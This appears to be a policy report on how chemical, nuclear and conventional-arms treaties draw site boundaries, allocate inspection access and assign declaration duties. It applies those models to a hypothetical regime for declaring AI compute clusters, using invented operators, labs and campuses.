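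### Unit, plant and plant site

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare "facilities" without defining the word. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a facility in the chemical industry can be a plant site, a plant within a site, or a unit within a plant.

A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical, such as a reactor vessel with its pipes and tanks. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that holds one or more units and whatever directly supports them, such as a control laboratory or a storage area for raw materials. A plant site consists of one or more plants that are locally integrated and "under one operational control". It also includes shared infrastructure, such as utilities, repair shops, a medical centre, a central laboratory and warehouses.

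The three levels let the treaty attach different duties to different areas. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, a state fills in one form for the plant site and another for each plant it must declare there. The levels are harder to tell apart in practice. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments, a building with several sets of production equipment is generally one plant with several units, though one plant can also extend over several connected buildings. The handbook lists confusion about the number of plants among the most common problems in declaring factories that make unscheduled chemicals.

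The treaty does not define "operational control" or "relatively self-contained", so national authorities have had to interpret them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the binding US definitions in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), which copy the treaty's wording. The bureau's five-page bulletin CWC-009, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), explains to companies how to apply them.

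### Four steps from the plant to the site

The method in CWC-009 starts with the smallest area and works outwards. The company first identifies the declared plant by finding the units that carry out the declarable activity, then the self-contained building or area around them. If a building has ten reactors and only one makes a declarable chemical, the plant is the whole building. Companies often mistakenly declare only the reactor or production line that makes the chemical.

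The second step is to identify who has operational control of the plant. The company moves up its organisation chart until it reaches the level responsible for budgets, profits or costs, production planning and decisions. This is more likely to be a business group, such as a division that makes all of the company's farm chemicals, than a plant supervisor.

From there the company works back down and includes every plant in the same place under the same control, even those that have nothing to do with declarable chemicals. "The same place" means one continuous piece of land. If a plant trucks its product in drums to another plant across town, the second plant is outside the site even if the same company owns it.

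The last step adds the common infrastructure that supports any of these plants, so a warehouse that serves only the undeclared plants still belongs to the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security compares the method to opening an umbrella. The company goes up the shaft to the level of control, then includes everything under the canopy.

### Fences, tenants and shared utilities

Several independent businesses may operate inside one fence, so CWC-009 allows a plant site to cover only part of the fenced area. It gives the example of an imaginary firm, Happy Family Chemicals, which has a large complex in Springfield and a separate business unit there called Global Agrochemicals. If that unit controls the declared plant, the declaration should name Global Agrochemicals as the site, because naming the whole complex would suggest that inspectors were coming to see all of it.

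Tenants under separate control are outside the site for the same reason. The bulletin excludes even a tenant with the same owner as the declared plant's operator, as long as the two businesses deal with each other by contract and no higher authority directs the tenant's output. The operator does not plan a tenant's production and may not have the tenant's records, so it would struggle to answer an inspector's questions about that production. If a tenant has a declarable plant of its own, that plant belongs to another site, which the state must also declare.

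Shared utilities follow a different rule. Common infrastructure can belong to a plant site even if another company runs it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this typically happens at large complexes with several controllers. For example, a waste treatment works run by the landlord would be part of an operator's site if it served that operator's plants. This makes practical sense because a factory's waste, stores and laboratory records can help show what it has been making. The rule also seems to imply that one treatment works could belong to several neighbouring plant sites at once, although each plant would belong to only one.

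The OPCW forms include a check on these boundaries. The form for a plant site has a single space for "the owner, company, or enterprise operating" it. The state enters the owner's name, or the operator's if another company operates the site. The form for each plant has a matching space. If the two names differ, the state should explain why it has not declared the plant as part of a separate site. The default is therefore that plants with different operators belong to separate sites.

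UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide by the UK's national authority for the treaty, contains no special rule for parks shared by several companies. It advises companies to have documents ready that prove who owns and operates the site, such as company registrations, environmental permits, leases or telephone bills. Inspectors compare these with the declaration. The guide describes differences in the site's name, owner, address or number of plants as common and minor, and companies usually correct them in the next declaration. Failing to declare a plant is more serious and leads to a request for corrected declarations.

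### The warning against drawing control too low

A company that put operational control at the level of a plant supervisor could turn one site into many. CWC-009 gives the hypothetical example of a complex with only four distinct business groups, where declaring 20 plant sites may be hard to justify. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such narrow sites to hinder inspectors, cause arguments during the visit and lead to an unfavourable report. It also tells companies to use the same level of control throughout a complex, so if one site corresponds to a business group, another should not correspond to a single workshop or the whole corporation.

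The bulletin also argues that declaring fewer, larger sites is in the company's own interest. With 20 sites, the company could face 20 separate inspections instead of four. A good report on a larger site can also make a return visit less likely, because the inspectors have already seen more of the complex.

This appeal would be weaker in a compute regime whose threshold applied to the site. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the declaration threshold applies to the plant, so a company cannot avoid declaring a plant by drawing a smaller site around it. Operator B in the invented example has 12,000 H100-equivalents on Campus 1. If a rule covered only sites above 10,000, Operator B could divide its holding into three sites of 4,000, declare none of them, and face no inspections rather than three. The rule itself would need to fix the level of control that defines a site, because the operator would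 gain from setting it too low.

### How the boundary sets access

The boundaries also determine how freely inspectors can move around. CWC-009 gives these levels of access:

| Area | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plant | Unimpeded | Unimpeded | Managed |
| Rest of the plant site | Managed | Agreed | Agreed |

Unimpeded access covers the entire declared plant, including units unconnected with the declared chemical. Managed access lets the company protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, and agreed access depends on what the two sides settle. Inspectors can enter areas outside the declared plant only to resolve a specific ambiguity they raised during the visit. If a site has both a Schedule 2 and a Schedule 3 plant, a team on a Schedule 2 inspection can enter the Schedule 3 plant only for that reason.

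A mistake in the plant boundary can therefore expose more of a site to inspectors than the treaty requires. The bulletin describes a company that declares Building 39 as a plant, along with a warehouse and a research centre that serve several plants. The warehouse and research centre are common infrastructure, which would normally be under managed or agreed access, but the company opens them to unimpeded access by listing them as part of the plant.

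Inspectors also get some view of neighbouring businesses. Where the plant site is only part of a large complex, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells the company to be ready to give inspectors an orientation tour of the whole complex, which lets them see at least the shared infrastructure. The Bureau also expects the company to show who has operational control, using organisation charts, contracts and signs. These rules concern routine inspections. Under a separate treaty procedure, one state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another, whether or not the site has been declared.

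### The rule applied to the two campuses

To apply the rule to chips, suppose any building with more than 16 H100-equivalents counts as a declared plant. Operator A's and Operator B's buildings on Campus 1 are then separate plant sites, because each company sets its own budget and plans its own capacity. Operator B also runs Campus 2, but that campus is a third site because it is 60 km away. The fibre link does not change this, since local integration requires one continuous piece of land.

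| Plant site | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A, Campus 1 | 18,000 | Lab L |
| Operator B, Campus 1 | 12,000 | Lab L and 40 small customers |
| Operator B, Campus 2 | 8,000 | Lab L |
| Operator C's hall, Campus 1 | 3,000, in one site or several | Firm F and other tenants |

Each chip belongs to exactly one site, so sites don't share chips as covered chip clusters can, and the entries add up to 41,000 chips. A substation serving all three operators could appear in several declarations without adding chips to the total.

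The rule is much less useful for finding a large training run. Lab L's 31,000 H100-equivalents are spread over three sites, and the site boundaries don't show any connection between them. The 26,000 joined by the fibre link are also split between two sites. A chemical inspector can usually treat a distant plant as a separate production process, but two distant data centres can train one model together. A verifier would need other information, such as the name of each large customer, to notice that the sites were being used for the same job.

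If Operator B keeps Lab L's 5,000 H100-equivalents and the 7,000 used by its 40 small customers in one building, they form one plant. A regime that copied the Schedule 2 rule would give inspectors unimpeded access to all 12,000, even though the small customers may have nothing to do with large-scale training. If the small customers' machines were in a separate building that did not need to be declared, inspectors would have only managed access to them.

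Even the finding that Operators A and B have control is open to question. In a chemical plant, the management that pays for the equipment usually also decides what it makes. Operator A pays for its chips and makes a profit or loss on them, but Lab L decides what they compute. CWC-009 supports treating Operator A as the controller, because a business that supplies its output under contract stays separate from its customer. But Lab L controls nearly all the software on the machines, while a customer who buys a chemical does not normally run the reactor. If control over use were decisive, Lab L would have one site of 23,000 on Campus 1 and another of 8,000 on Campus 2, and Operator B would be left with 7,000. Treating Operator A as the controller is still more practical, because the site boundary then stays the same when a customer leaves.

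The same choice affects the real campus at Abilene. The buildings for OpenAI and those planned for Microsoft are separate sites if control lies with whoever runs the machines, but a single site if it lies with whoever runs the buildings and one company runs them all. In either case, the landowner's substations could be part of a site as common infrastructure.

### Operator C's hall

The chemical definitions conflict when applied to a hall whose tenants run their own machines. A plant is a relatively self-contained building, and the OPCW handbook generally treats several sets of equipment in one building as units of one plant. By that reasoning, the hall is one plant of 3,000 H100-equivalents and the tenants' cages are its units. But the form for a plant has space for only one operator, and no single company plans production for all the cages.

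If operational control determines the boundaries of a site, each tenant has its own. Firm F's site has 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the other tenants' sites have the remaining 2,000 between them. The hall's power and cooling would be common infrastructure, although Operator C runs them. This fits the bulletin's treatment of tenants, but a locked cage that depends on the building for power and cooling is not really a self-contained plant.

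The choice affects how complete the declarations are. Suppose the other 2,000 H100-equivalents belonged to 125 tenants with 16 each. If each tenant were a separate site, none would have to declare anything, because none would have more than 16. The declaration would cover all 2,000 if the hall were one site.

Privacy is a reason to treat Firm F's cage, rather than the whole hall, as the declared plant. If the hall is one plant, an inspection prompted by Firm F's chips could give inspectors unimpeded access to every other tenant's machines. A compute rule could require declaration of the whole hall but limit unimpeded access to the cage. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state already declares the whole plant site, but inspectors have unimpeded access only to certain plants within it.

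### How fast use can change hands

States declare past activity at Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites within 90 days of the end of each year, and planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins. If a plant later plans to start making another declarable chemical, the state must declare this at least five days in advance. According to the OPCW handbook, many of these extra declarations arrive late, and inspectors sometimes discover the activity themselves.

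A state can wait until its next regular declaration to name a new operator. If a Schedule 2 site changed hands at the beginning of April, just after the state had reported on the past year, the next declaration would be due about seven months later, in early November. This delay matters less for chemical plants than for AI chips, because a plant's equipment and products may stay much the same under a new operator, while a new user can put chips to a completely different use. Operator B could move 7,000 H100-equivalents from its small customers to Lab L as soon as its contracts allowed, without changing the plant site's boundary or operator.

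Late updates also cause trouble when activity stops. For factories that make unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW takes a missing update to mean that nothing has changed. Some governments thought they could remove a factory from the list by leaving it out of the annual update, so inspectors made unnecessary visits to factories that no longer had to be declared. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that states replace the entire list every year. Most agreed, and states now replace about 99% of the entries annually. A compute register could do the same, but a yearly list of customers would often be out of date by the time the verifier received it.

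Past activity is also easier to reconstruct at a chemical plant than at a compute site. As UKNA explains, inspectors do a mass balance for scheduled chemicals, comparing what a site bought and produced with what it used, sold or threw away. They can also take samples. A finished training run leaves no residue in the chips, so inspectors would depend on whatever records the operator and the customer had kept. A similar balance for Operator B's building on Campus 1 would have to account for about 105 million H100-equivalent hours a year.

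The chemical rules have one useful method for equipment that can change its use. If a plant makes different products at different times, the state declares its capacity for a Schedule 2 chemical as if the plant made only that chemical for a whole year. Similarly, Operator B would declare all 12,000 H100-equivalents on Campus 1 as training capacity, whoever was renting them. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or half as many in 16-bit arithmetic. The declared capacity would stay correct however often the customers changed, as long as Operator B did not add or remove chips, but a verifier could not learn from it how much of the capacity Lab L was using.

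## How do nuclear safeguards and military treaties divide shared places?

The chemical rule uses one boundary, which follows operational control and also determines how much of a complex inspectors can see. Nuclear safeguards use two sets of boundaries, one for counting material and one for describing buildings. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, puts a boundary around a whole military base and then divides the base among the units that hold weapons there.

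### Counting nuclear material by area

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections under agreements that follow the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Specialists call this model INFCIRC/153, after its document number.

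Under the model, a facility is a reactor, a critical facility (a low-power assembly for experiments), one of four kinds of processing plant, or a separate store. Any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material is also a facility. The effective kilogram, like the H100-equivalent, lets officials add up things of unequal importance. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium with an enrichment of at least 1%,

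effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment².

Enrichment is the share of the uranium made up of the isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233. At 20% enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium make one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²). At 4% it takes 625 kilograms, and at 90% about 1.23. The definition of a facility contains nothing about who owns or runs it.

The accounts use a smaller unit, the material balance area. An area qualifies if someone can measure how much material enters and leaves it and, when necessary, how much is inside. Records of each transfer name the area the material left and the area that received it, so a batch belongs to one area at a time. At intervals the operator measures everything in the area, and the result should match the records:

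material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

The IAEA's conclusion is the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for in each area, with a margin of error. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, small measurement errors can produce a difference between the recorded and measured amounts even if nobody has taken anything.

IAEA officials base the size of an area partly on how accurately they can draw up a balance for it. They may combine several areas into one, including areas at different sites, if this suits their checks. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors could then presumably measure what enters and leaves the step without studying it. The state reports changes in each area within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred.

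### Describing buildings by site

Inspectors cannot tell from accounts of declared material whether somebody is doing undeclared nuclear work in the building next door. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on every nuclear site and its use, and supply a map. The model's text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

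Article 18 defines a site as the area that the state marked out in the design information it gave the IAEA for a facility, or in its information on certain smaller locations. The site also includes all co-located installations "for the provision or use of essential services", such as waste treatment and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) add substations, cooling towers, workshops and general stores if they are in the same place. A neighbouring building that provides training or computing services may also belong to the site. Ownership should not affect whether a building is part of the site.

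The state draws the boundary itself, so it could leave something out. If a boundary looks odd, for example because it seems to bend around one building, the guidelines recommend that the state explain why. Most sites are one continuous area, but a site can have separate parts if an essential service is some distance away.

The boundary affects how quickly inspectors can reach a building. The protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, but inspectors who are already on a site for a routine inspection can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice. They may use this access selectively to look for undeclared material and activities, but they may not systematically verify everything the state has described.

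The protocol also lets the IAEA ask about a location outside the site boundary that it thinks might be functionally related to the site. The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe the activities there and identify the person or entity carrying them out. Under a similar rule for AI, a verifier who knew about the fibre link in the invented example could ask what Campus 2 does for Operator A's building, and a full answer would include Lab L's name.

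### Research centres and universities

The IAEA guidelines include a sample declaration from an invented country, Ruritania, whose nuclear research centre is a single site. The form has 26 entries: three nuclear facilities, 19 other buildings and four security gates. The facilities are a pilot enrichment plant, a fuel-making and testing facility, and a research reactor. The other buildings include a cafeteria and a visitor centre, which are listed because they are on the site, even though nobody does nuclear work in them.

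Another government agency leases about a third of the centre's enrichment development building. Ruritania still declares the building as one entry and notes that managed access may apply in some areas. Similarly, a single entry could cover all of Operator C's hall, with a note that Firm F rents a cage there and that inspectors may face limits inside it. This would avoid having to decide whether the cage is a separate site.

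Three more buildings used to be inside the centre's boundary. They housed studies on extracting uranium from low-grade ore, until Ruritania ended the work and sold the buildings to private companies in bio-engineering and solid-state physics. The new boundary leaves them out. Ruritania explains why in an attachment and says the owners are willing to meet the IAEA. Ownership should not matter, so the exclusion is presumably justified because the uranium work has ended, not because the buildings were sold.

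Universities and former nuclear centres that now do mainly other work are harder to divide. The guidelines advise states to declare the buildings relevant to the site's nuclear activities and to describe others nearby in an attachment. Describing buildings that used to contain nuclear material is particularly important, even when they are outside the site. A site might also be a single room in a hospital whose radiotherapy machine has depleted-uranium shielding, although the IAEA would prefer the state to request an exemption.

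Every entry in a declaration has a reference number, and related entries can cite one another. This would help when a compute site appears in two declarations. If Lab L's declaration of 31,000 H100-equivalents cited the operators' entries for the same chips, a verifier would know not to count those chips twice, which would give a false total of 72,000.

### Chips counted by area

In the invented example, each operator's building could be a material balance area. Campus 1 would have three areas with 18,000, 12,000 and 3,000 H100-equivalents, and Campus 2 would be a fourth with 8,000. Suppose all the chips are H100s, and in one quarter Operator B installs 600 new ones on Campus 1 and sends 500 old ones from there to Campus 2. The total recorded for Operator B's area on Campus 1 should then rise from 12,000 chips to 12,100. If a count finds 12,090, ten are unaccounted for. If Campus 2 has recorded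 510 arrivals instead of 500, the missing ten probably went there.

Accounting should be easier for chips than for much nuclear material. Chips are separate items, and if they have serial numbers, the operator can count them exactly. The count should match the records, so an inspector would not have to decide whether a small shortfall is a measurement error or a theft.

A verifier could also use the rule on combining areas to work out how much compute a single user has. Operator B's building would need two areas, one for Lab L's 5,000 H100-equivalents and one for the 7,000 that serve small customers. The verifier could then combine Lab L's area with Operator A's building and Campus 2. The accounts would show 31,000 for Lab L, 7,000 for the small customers and 3,000 in the colocation hall, which still add up to 41,000. Covered chip clusters do not add up this way because they can overlap.

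An IAEA safeguards agreement normally covers one state, so an area that crossed the border between States X and Y would need an agreement with both. The areas would also have to change whenever Lab L rented more machines or gave some up. Permanent areas that follow walls would be easier to maintain, and a separate record could show who uses the chips in each.

Under nuclear safeguards, states report changes in nuclear material monthly but update their descriptions of buildings only once a year, by 15 May. For AI, a monthly account of the chips and a yearly description of the campus would probably be enough, though both would be too infrequent to keep up with changes of user.

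### Units that share a military base

The CFE treaty limited five kinds of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) distinguishes the place inspectors travel to from the holder whose equipment they check.

The holder is an "object of verification", usually a brigade, a regiment or a unit of similar rank that has equipment subject to limits. A battalion, one level lower, counts as a separate object if it has its own location. Storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields can also be objects. The protocol therefore fixes the level of command at which counting starts, which the chemical treaty leaves open.

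A "declared site" is a place that contains one or more objects of verification. It covers everything inside the base's outer boundary, plus associated land such as firing ranges and storage areas where the equipment is routinely present. If two regiments share a base, the base is one declared site with two objects.

Inspectors choose the site first and the object later, so they can keep the object secret until they are on the base. An inspecting state gives at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the country. The team names the first site between one and 16 hours after it arrives, and the host must normally get the team there within nine hours of the site being named. At the site, the inspectors receive a diagram and have half an hour to choose an object.

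### Exclusive and common areas

The site diagram shows the perimeter, entrances, major buildings and roads. It also shows the precise boundaries of the areas that belong exclusively to each object, labelled with the unit's record number. Land that the diagram does not assign to one object is common.

At a declared military site, inspectors who have chosen one regiment can go anywhere except areas exclusive to objects they have not chosen. This includes all common areas except sensitive points and certain small buildings. A unit that wants privacy therefore has to mark its area accurately on the site diagram. At a chemical site, by contrast, inspectors can move freely only in the declared plant and need a reason to go elsewhere.

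The protocol also covers equipment that is not where the diagram suggests. If tanks that belong to the chosen regiment are in another unit's exclusive area, the hosts must give the inspectors access to them during the same inspection. If equipment is in a common area, the hosts must say which unit holds it. They must also explain any difference between the numbers on the base and the last numbers their state reported, including where missing equipment has gone and where extra equipment came from. These rules prevent a regiment from hiding tanks in another unit's area, provided that the hosts answer honestly or the inspectors can check their answers.

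If the team decides to inspect a second unit on the same base, it can start within three hours. This counts as another inspection.

### Quotas that follow the number of holders

The number of inspections a state had to accept depended on how many objects of verification it had. The quota was 20% of that number in the first 120 days after the treaty entered into force, 10% a year during the three-year period for reducing forces, 20% in the 120 days after that, and 15% a year from then on. The minimum was one inspection a year. Forces stationed abroad were counted separately from the host country's own.

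A state with 200 objects thus had to accept up to 30 inspections a year in the final phase, whether the objects were on 200 bases or 50. If inspectors had picked objects at random, each object would have had about a 44% chance of going five years without an inspection (0.85⁵), but inspectors could return to the units that interested them most.

Inspectors could also request a challenge inspection away from declared sites. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty notes that a state could refuse a challenge inspection but not an inspection of a declared site. A challenge inspection could cover an area of at most 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across. The two campuses in the example are 60 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not cover both.

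Suppose that State X has 25 campuses with four holders of chips on each. A quota of 15% of holders would allow 15 inspections a year, while 15% of campuses would allow about four. If the quota counts holders, a state cannot reduce inspections by putting more holders on the same campus. It could still reduce them by merging several holders into one on paper, so the rule would need a fixed definition of a holder, like the treaty's brigade or regiment.

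This quota is weak because it counts small and large holders equally. Firm F's 1,000 H100-equivalents would add as much to the quota as Lab L's 23,000 on Campus 1. In the IAEA model, inspection depends more on the amount of material. Facilities with no more than five effective kilograms get at most one routine inspection a year, while large plants that handle plutonium can get at least 450 inspector-days. A compute regime could combine the two methods by basing the number of inspections on the number of holders and giving larger holders more of them.

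### Boundaries in the nuclear arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union also used site diagrams in START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* sets out what the diagrams had to show. For each maintenance facility, they had to show a name, a reference point and an approximate boundary. For a garrison for rail-based missiles, they also had to show the parking sites, rail entrances and connecting lines. A simplified diagram of the whole base showed the main roads linking the maintenance facility to the groups of missile silos or other areas where the missiles were kept.

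This diagram could show how distant parts of one missile base belonged together without treating all the land between them as a single inspection area. A compute declaration could use the same method for Campus 1 and Campus 2. Each campus would have its own detailed diagram, and a simple overview would show the fibre between the campuses, its capacity and the buildings it connects.

New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, kept an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Defence IQ. A fixed number is easy to plan for, but each site is less likely to be inspected as the number of sites grows. The CFE's percentage-based quota avoids this problem, which would matter for an industry that is adding data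 centres quickly.

Neither treaty now operates. The United States found in January 2023 that Russia was violating New START by refusing to facilitate inspections, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. NATO members had earlier refused to ratify an updated version of the CFE treaty because of Russia's military presence in Moldova and Georgia, according to the center's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). Russia left the CFE treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The collapse of both treaties shows that inspection rights can disappear while the equipment remains, though better marking of shared bases would probably not have saved either one.

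### A site diagram for Campus 1

The CFE method could treat any customer or service with sole use of more than 16 H100-equivalents on a campus as an object of verification. Lab L would then be one object on Campus 1, even though its machines are in two operators' buildings. Operator B's shared cloud service would be another, because no single customer has sole use of those machines. The sketch below assumes Operator B keeps Lab L's machines in separate rows.

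| Area on the diagram | Marking | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A's machine halls | Exclusive to Lab L | 18,000 |
| Some rows in Operator B's building | Exclusive to Lab L | 5,000 |
| Other rows in Operator B's building | Exclusive to the shared cloud service | 7,000 |
| Firm F's cage in Operator C's hall | Exclusive to Firm F | 1,000 |
| Other cages in Operator C's hall | Exclusive to the small tenants as a group | 2,000 |
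| Substation, cooling plant, fibre rooms, loading docks, parts stores, corridors | Common | None installed |

The small tenants count as one object here, and Operator C is responsible for them. Similarly, under the CFE treaty, units below battalion size can count as part of the larger unit that commands them. The comparison is loose because Operator C does not direct its tenants.

Inspectors who chose Lab L could enter Operator A's halls and Lab L's rows in Operator B's building in one inspection. They could also see all the common areas, but not Firm F's cage. In the fibre rooms, they could check whether cables connect the operators' buildings and where the link to Campus 2 enters. If they found boxes of spare chips in a shared store, their hosts would have to say whose they were.

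This arrangement protects Firm F better than treating the hall as one declared plant with unimpeded access. It also groups Lab L's 23,000 H100-equivalents on the campus, which the chemical rule does not do. Lab L's 8,000 on Campus 2 would appear on another diagram, so the two diagrams would need a common record number for Lab L.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tank needs its crew with it, and a reactor or processing plant can use nuclear material only if the material is there, so the location of the equipment or material is good evidence of who can use it. Location is weaker evidence for chips, because someone on another continent can use them. Lab L may have no staff on Campus 1, and the hosts there could show inspectors every machine without knowing what it was computing. A person who can explain Lab L's workloads may therefore have to join the inspection remotely.

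Remote use also makes an exclusive area less reliable. A tank regiment that borrows vehicles from its neighbour has to move them, which inspectors can see. Operator B's software could assign 2,000 machines from the shared cloud service to Lab L without anybody touching them. The CFE rule on equipment in a neighbour's area suggests that an inspection of Lab L should include those machines, but only the allocation records would identify them. The diagram would still show the building's layout correctly, but it would give the wrong user for the rows holding those machines.

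Warning time is another problem, because the CFE protocol gives the inspected state up to six hours to prepare a declared site after the inspectors name it. A regiment can move some of its tanks in that time, but this takes effort and may leave traces. An AI company could save the progress of a training run, stop it and continue it on another campus. The inspectors would then find the declared number of chips in the right building, running permitted work.

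Nuclear material accounting is similarly limited. Making a bomb requires taking nuclear material out of its declared use, and a careful balance may reveal the loss. But an AI company can use chips for a prohibited training run without moving them, so a count of its chips would still be correct. Counting can detect chips moved to an undeclared site, but verifying what the declared chips do requires other evidence.

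CFE inspectors also have no right to enter a building if their hosts object and its only entrances are doors no more than two metres wide. This limit makes sense when the smallest object of interest is an armoured vehicle or an artillery piece. Servers with AI chips fit through ordinary doors, so a compute agreement could not use door width to decide which rooms are private. It would have to use something that large numbers of chips need, such as electrical power or cooling.

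## Who should file the declaration: the owner, the operator or the tenant?

The chemical, nuclear and military treaties all put the duty to declare on states. Where private companies run a site, the state must get the figures from one of them before it can declare, and at a shared site several companies could supply them. The main candidates are the owner of the chips, the operator that runs them and the tenant that uses them. A good filer knows the figures, can prove them, is subject to legal enforcement and has little to gain from a false declaration.

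### What each filer can prove

A verifier can compare a chip owner's invoices with the chipmaker's sales records, and any lender that has taken the chips as security will have its own list. This evidence gets weaker after delivery, because an owner need not tell the maker when it moves or resells chips, and has reason to hide it if doing so is illegal. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites Megaspeed as a sign that computing capacity reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States. Other owners would be poor filers because they lack first-hand knowledge of the site. An investment vehicle that exists only to hold chips may have no staff there, so it could only repeat what the operator told it.

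A compute provider, which runs chips and rents them out, can prove who has them now. Heim and colleagues think a provider's billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computing a job used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to confirm finer details, such as which data a model trained on. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some away, and to banks, which keep records to prevent money laundering.

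The operator is also easy to reach, since its building cannot be moved abroad. Under US export controls, the maximum civil fine for a violation is about $370,000 or twice the value involved, whichever is greater, according to the lawyers on Mondaq. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a violation involving 1,000 chips, the number Firm F has, could bring a fine of up to about $62 million. An operator gains less from hiding a training run than the company training the model. Still, it may be slow to question a customer that rents 13,000 of its chips, as Lab L does from Operator B.

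Operator C would be a weaker filer, because it would have to get the number of chips from its tenants.

The tenant knows most about how the chips are used, and Lab L could prove its use with its job records, code and contracts with both operators. But a limit on training would restrict Lab L more than anyone else on the two campuses, so it has the strongest motive to leave something out. If Lab L is based abroad and owns nothing at the site, the host state may have little to fine or seize. Small tenants would mainly add paperwork. Operator B's 40 small customers would have to file 40 forms for 7,000 H100-equivalents that Operator B could report in one line.

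Some tenants rent through a broker. San Francisco Compute vets data centres and rents out their capacity to AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The data centre's records may then list only the broker as customer, and the AI company's records may list only the broker as supplier.

### Declarations by place and by company

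A declaration by place lists what is in a building, whoever uses it. A declaration by company lists everything that one company owns, runs or uses, wherever it is. For example, thezvi noted in *AI #167* in May 2026 that Anthropic was leasing Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. A register of places would list the chips at Colossus 1 and probably name SpaceX. A filing by Anthropic would list them alongside the chips it rents from Amazon and Google.

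If a declaration lists compute by building, inspectors can visit the building to check it, and the state where the building stands can punish a false declaration. But a list of buildings splits up one tenant's holdings and can miss small or unusual sites. The chief technology officer of San Francisco Compute found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop, which an official compiling a list of data centres might well overlook. A company that rented those servers would know about them and could report them.

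Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of authorisation to receive advanced chips under the US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The first let an approved company build data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The second approved a company for specified places, up to a specified scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security separated the two partly because different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the machines, protect the software and use the computing. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

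Energy use is normally reported per site. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centres to report their energy performance, and DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* describes proposed disclosure rules that also cover water. These figures could help check a chip declaration. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the 3,000 in Operator C's hall would draw about 4.2 megawatts. If the tenants declared only 2,000, about 1.4 megawatts would be unexplained, though the reading would not show which tenant had left chips out.

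Malaysia may come closer to a compute declaration. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official could then compare the number of chips delivered to a building with the electricity it consumed.

### American rules on customers

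Under Executive Order 14110, whoever acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report it. Operator A clearly possesses its chips. Lab L only rents them, so it could have argued that it possessed no cluster, but it would still have had to report a large enough training run.

Cloud companies had a separate duty. Heim and colleagues describe a Customer Identification Program, under which providers would check foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. They wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers that use computing on the scale of the leading AI developers. Without that extension, the providers' reports would have left out an American company in Lab L's position. Revoking the order removed the instruction behind both the reports on foreign customers' training runs and the cluster reports.

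Export controls have since reintroduced customer checks. A Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the company receiving the chips screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026 for customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give such customers access to more than 12 million in Total Processing Performance. At 15,840 per H100, that is about 758 H100s. The threshold counts only the computing power these customers can access, so a data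 centre with 100,000 chips could be below it while another with 1,000 was above it.

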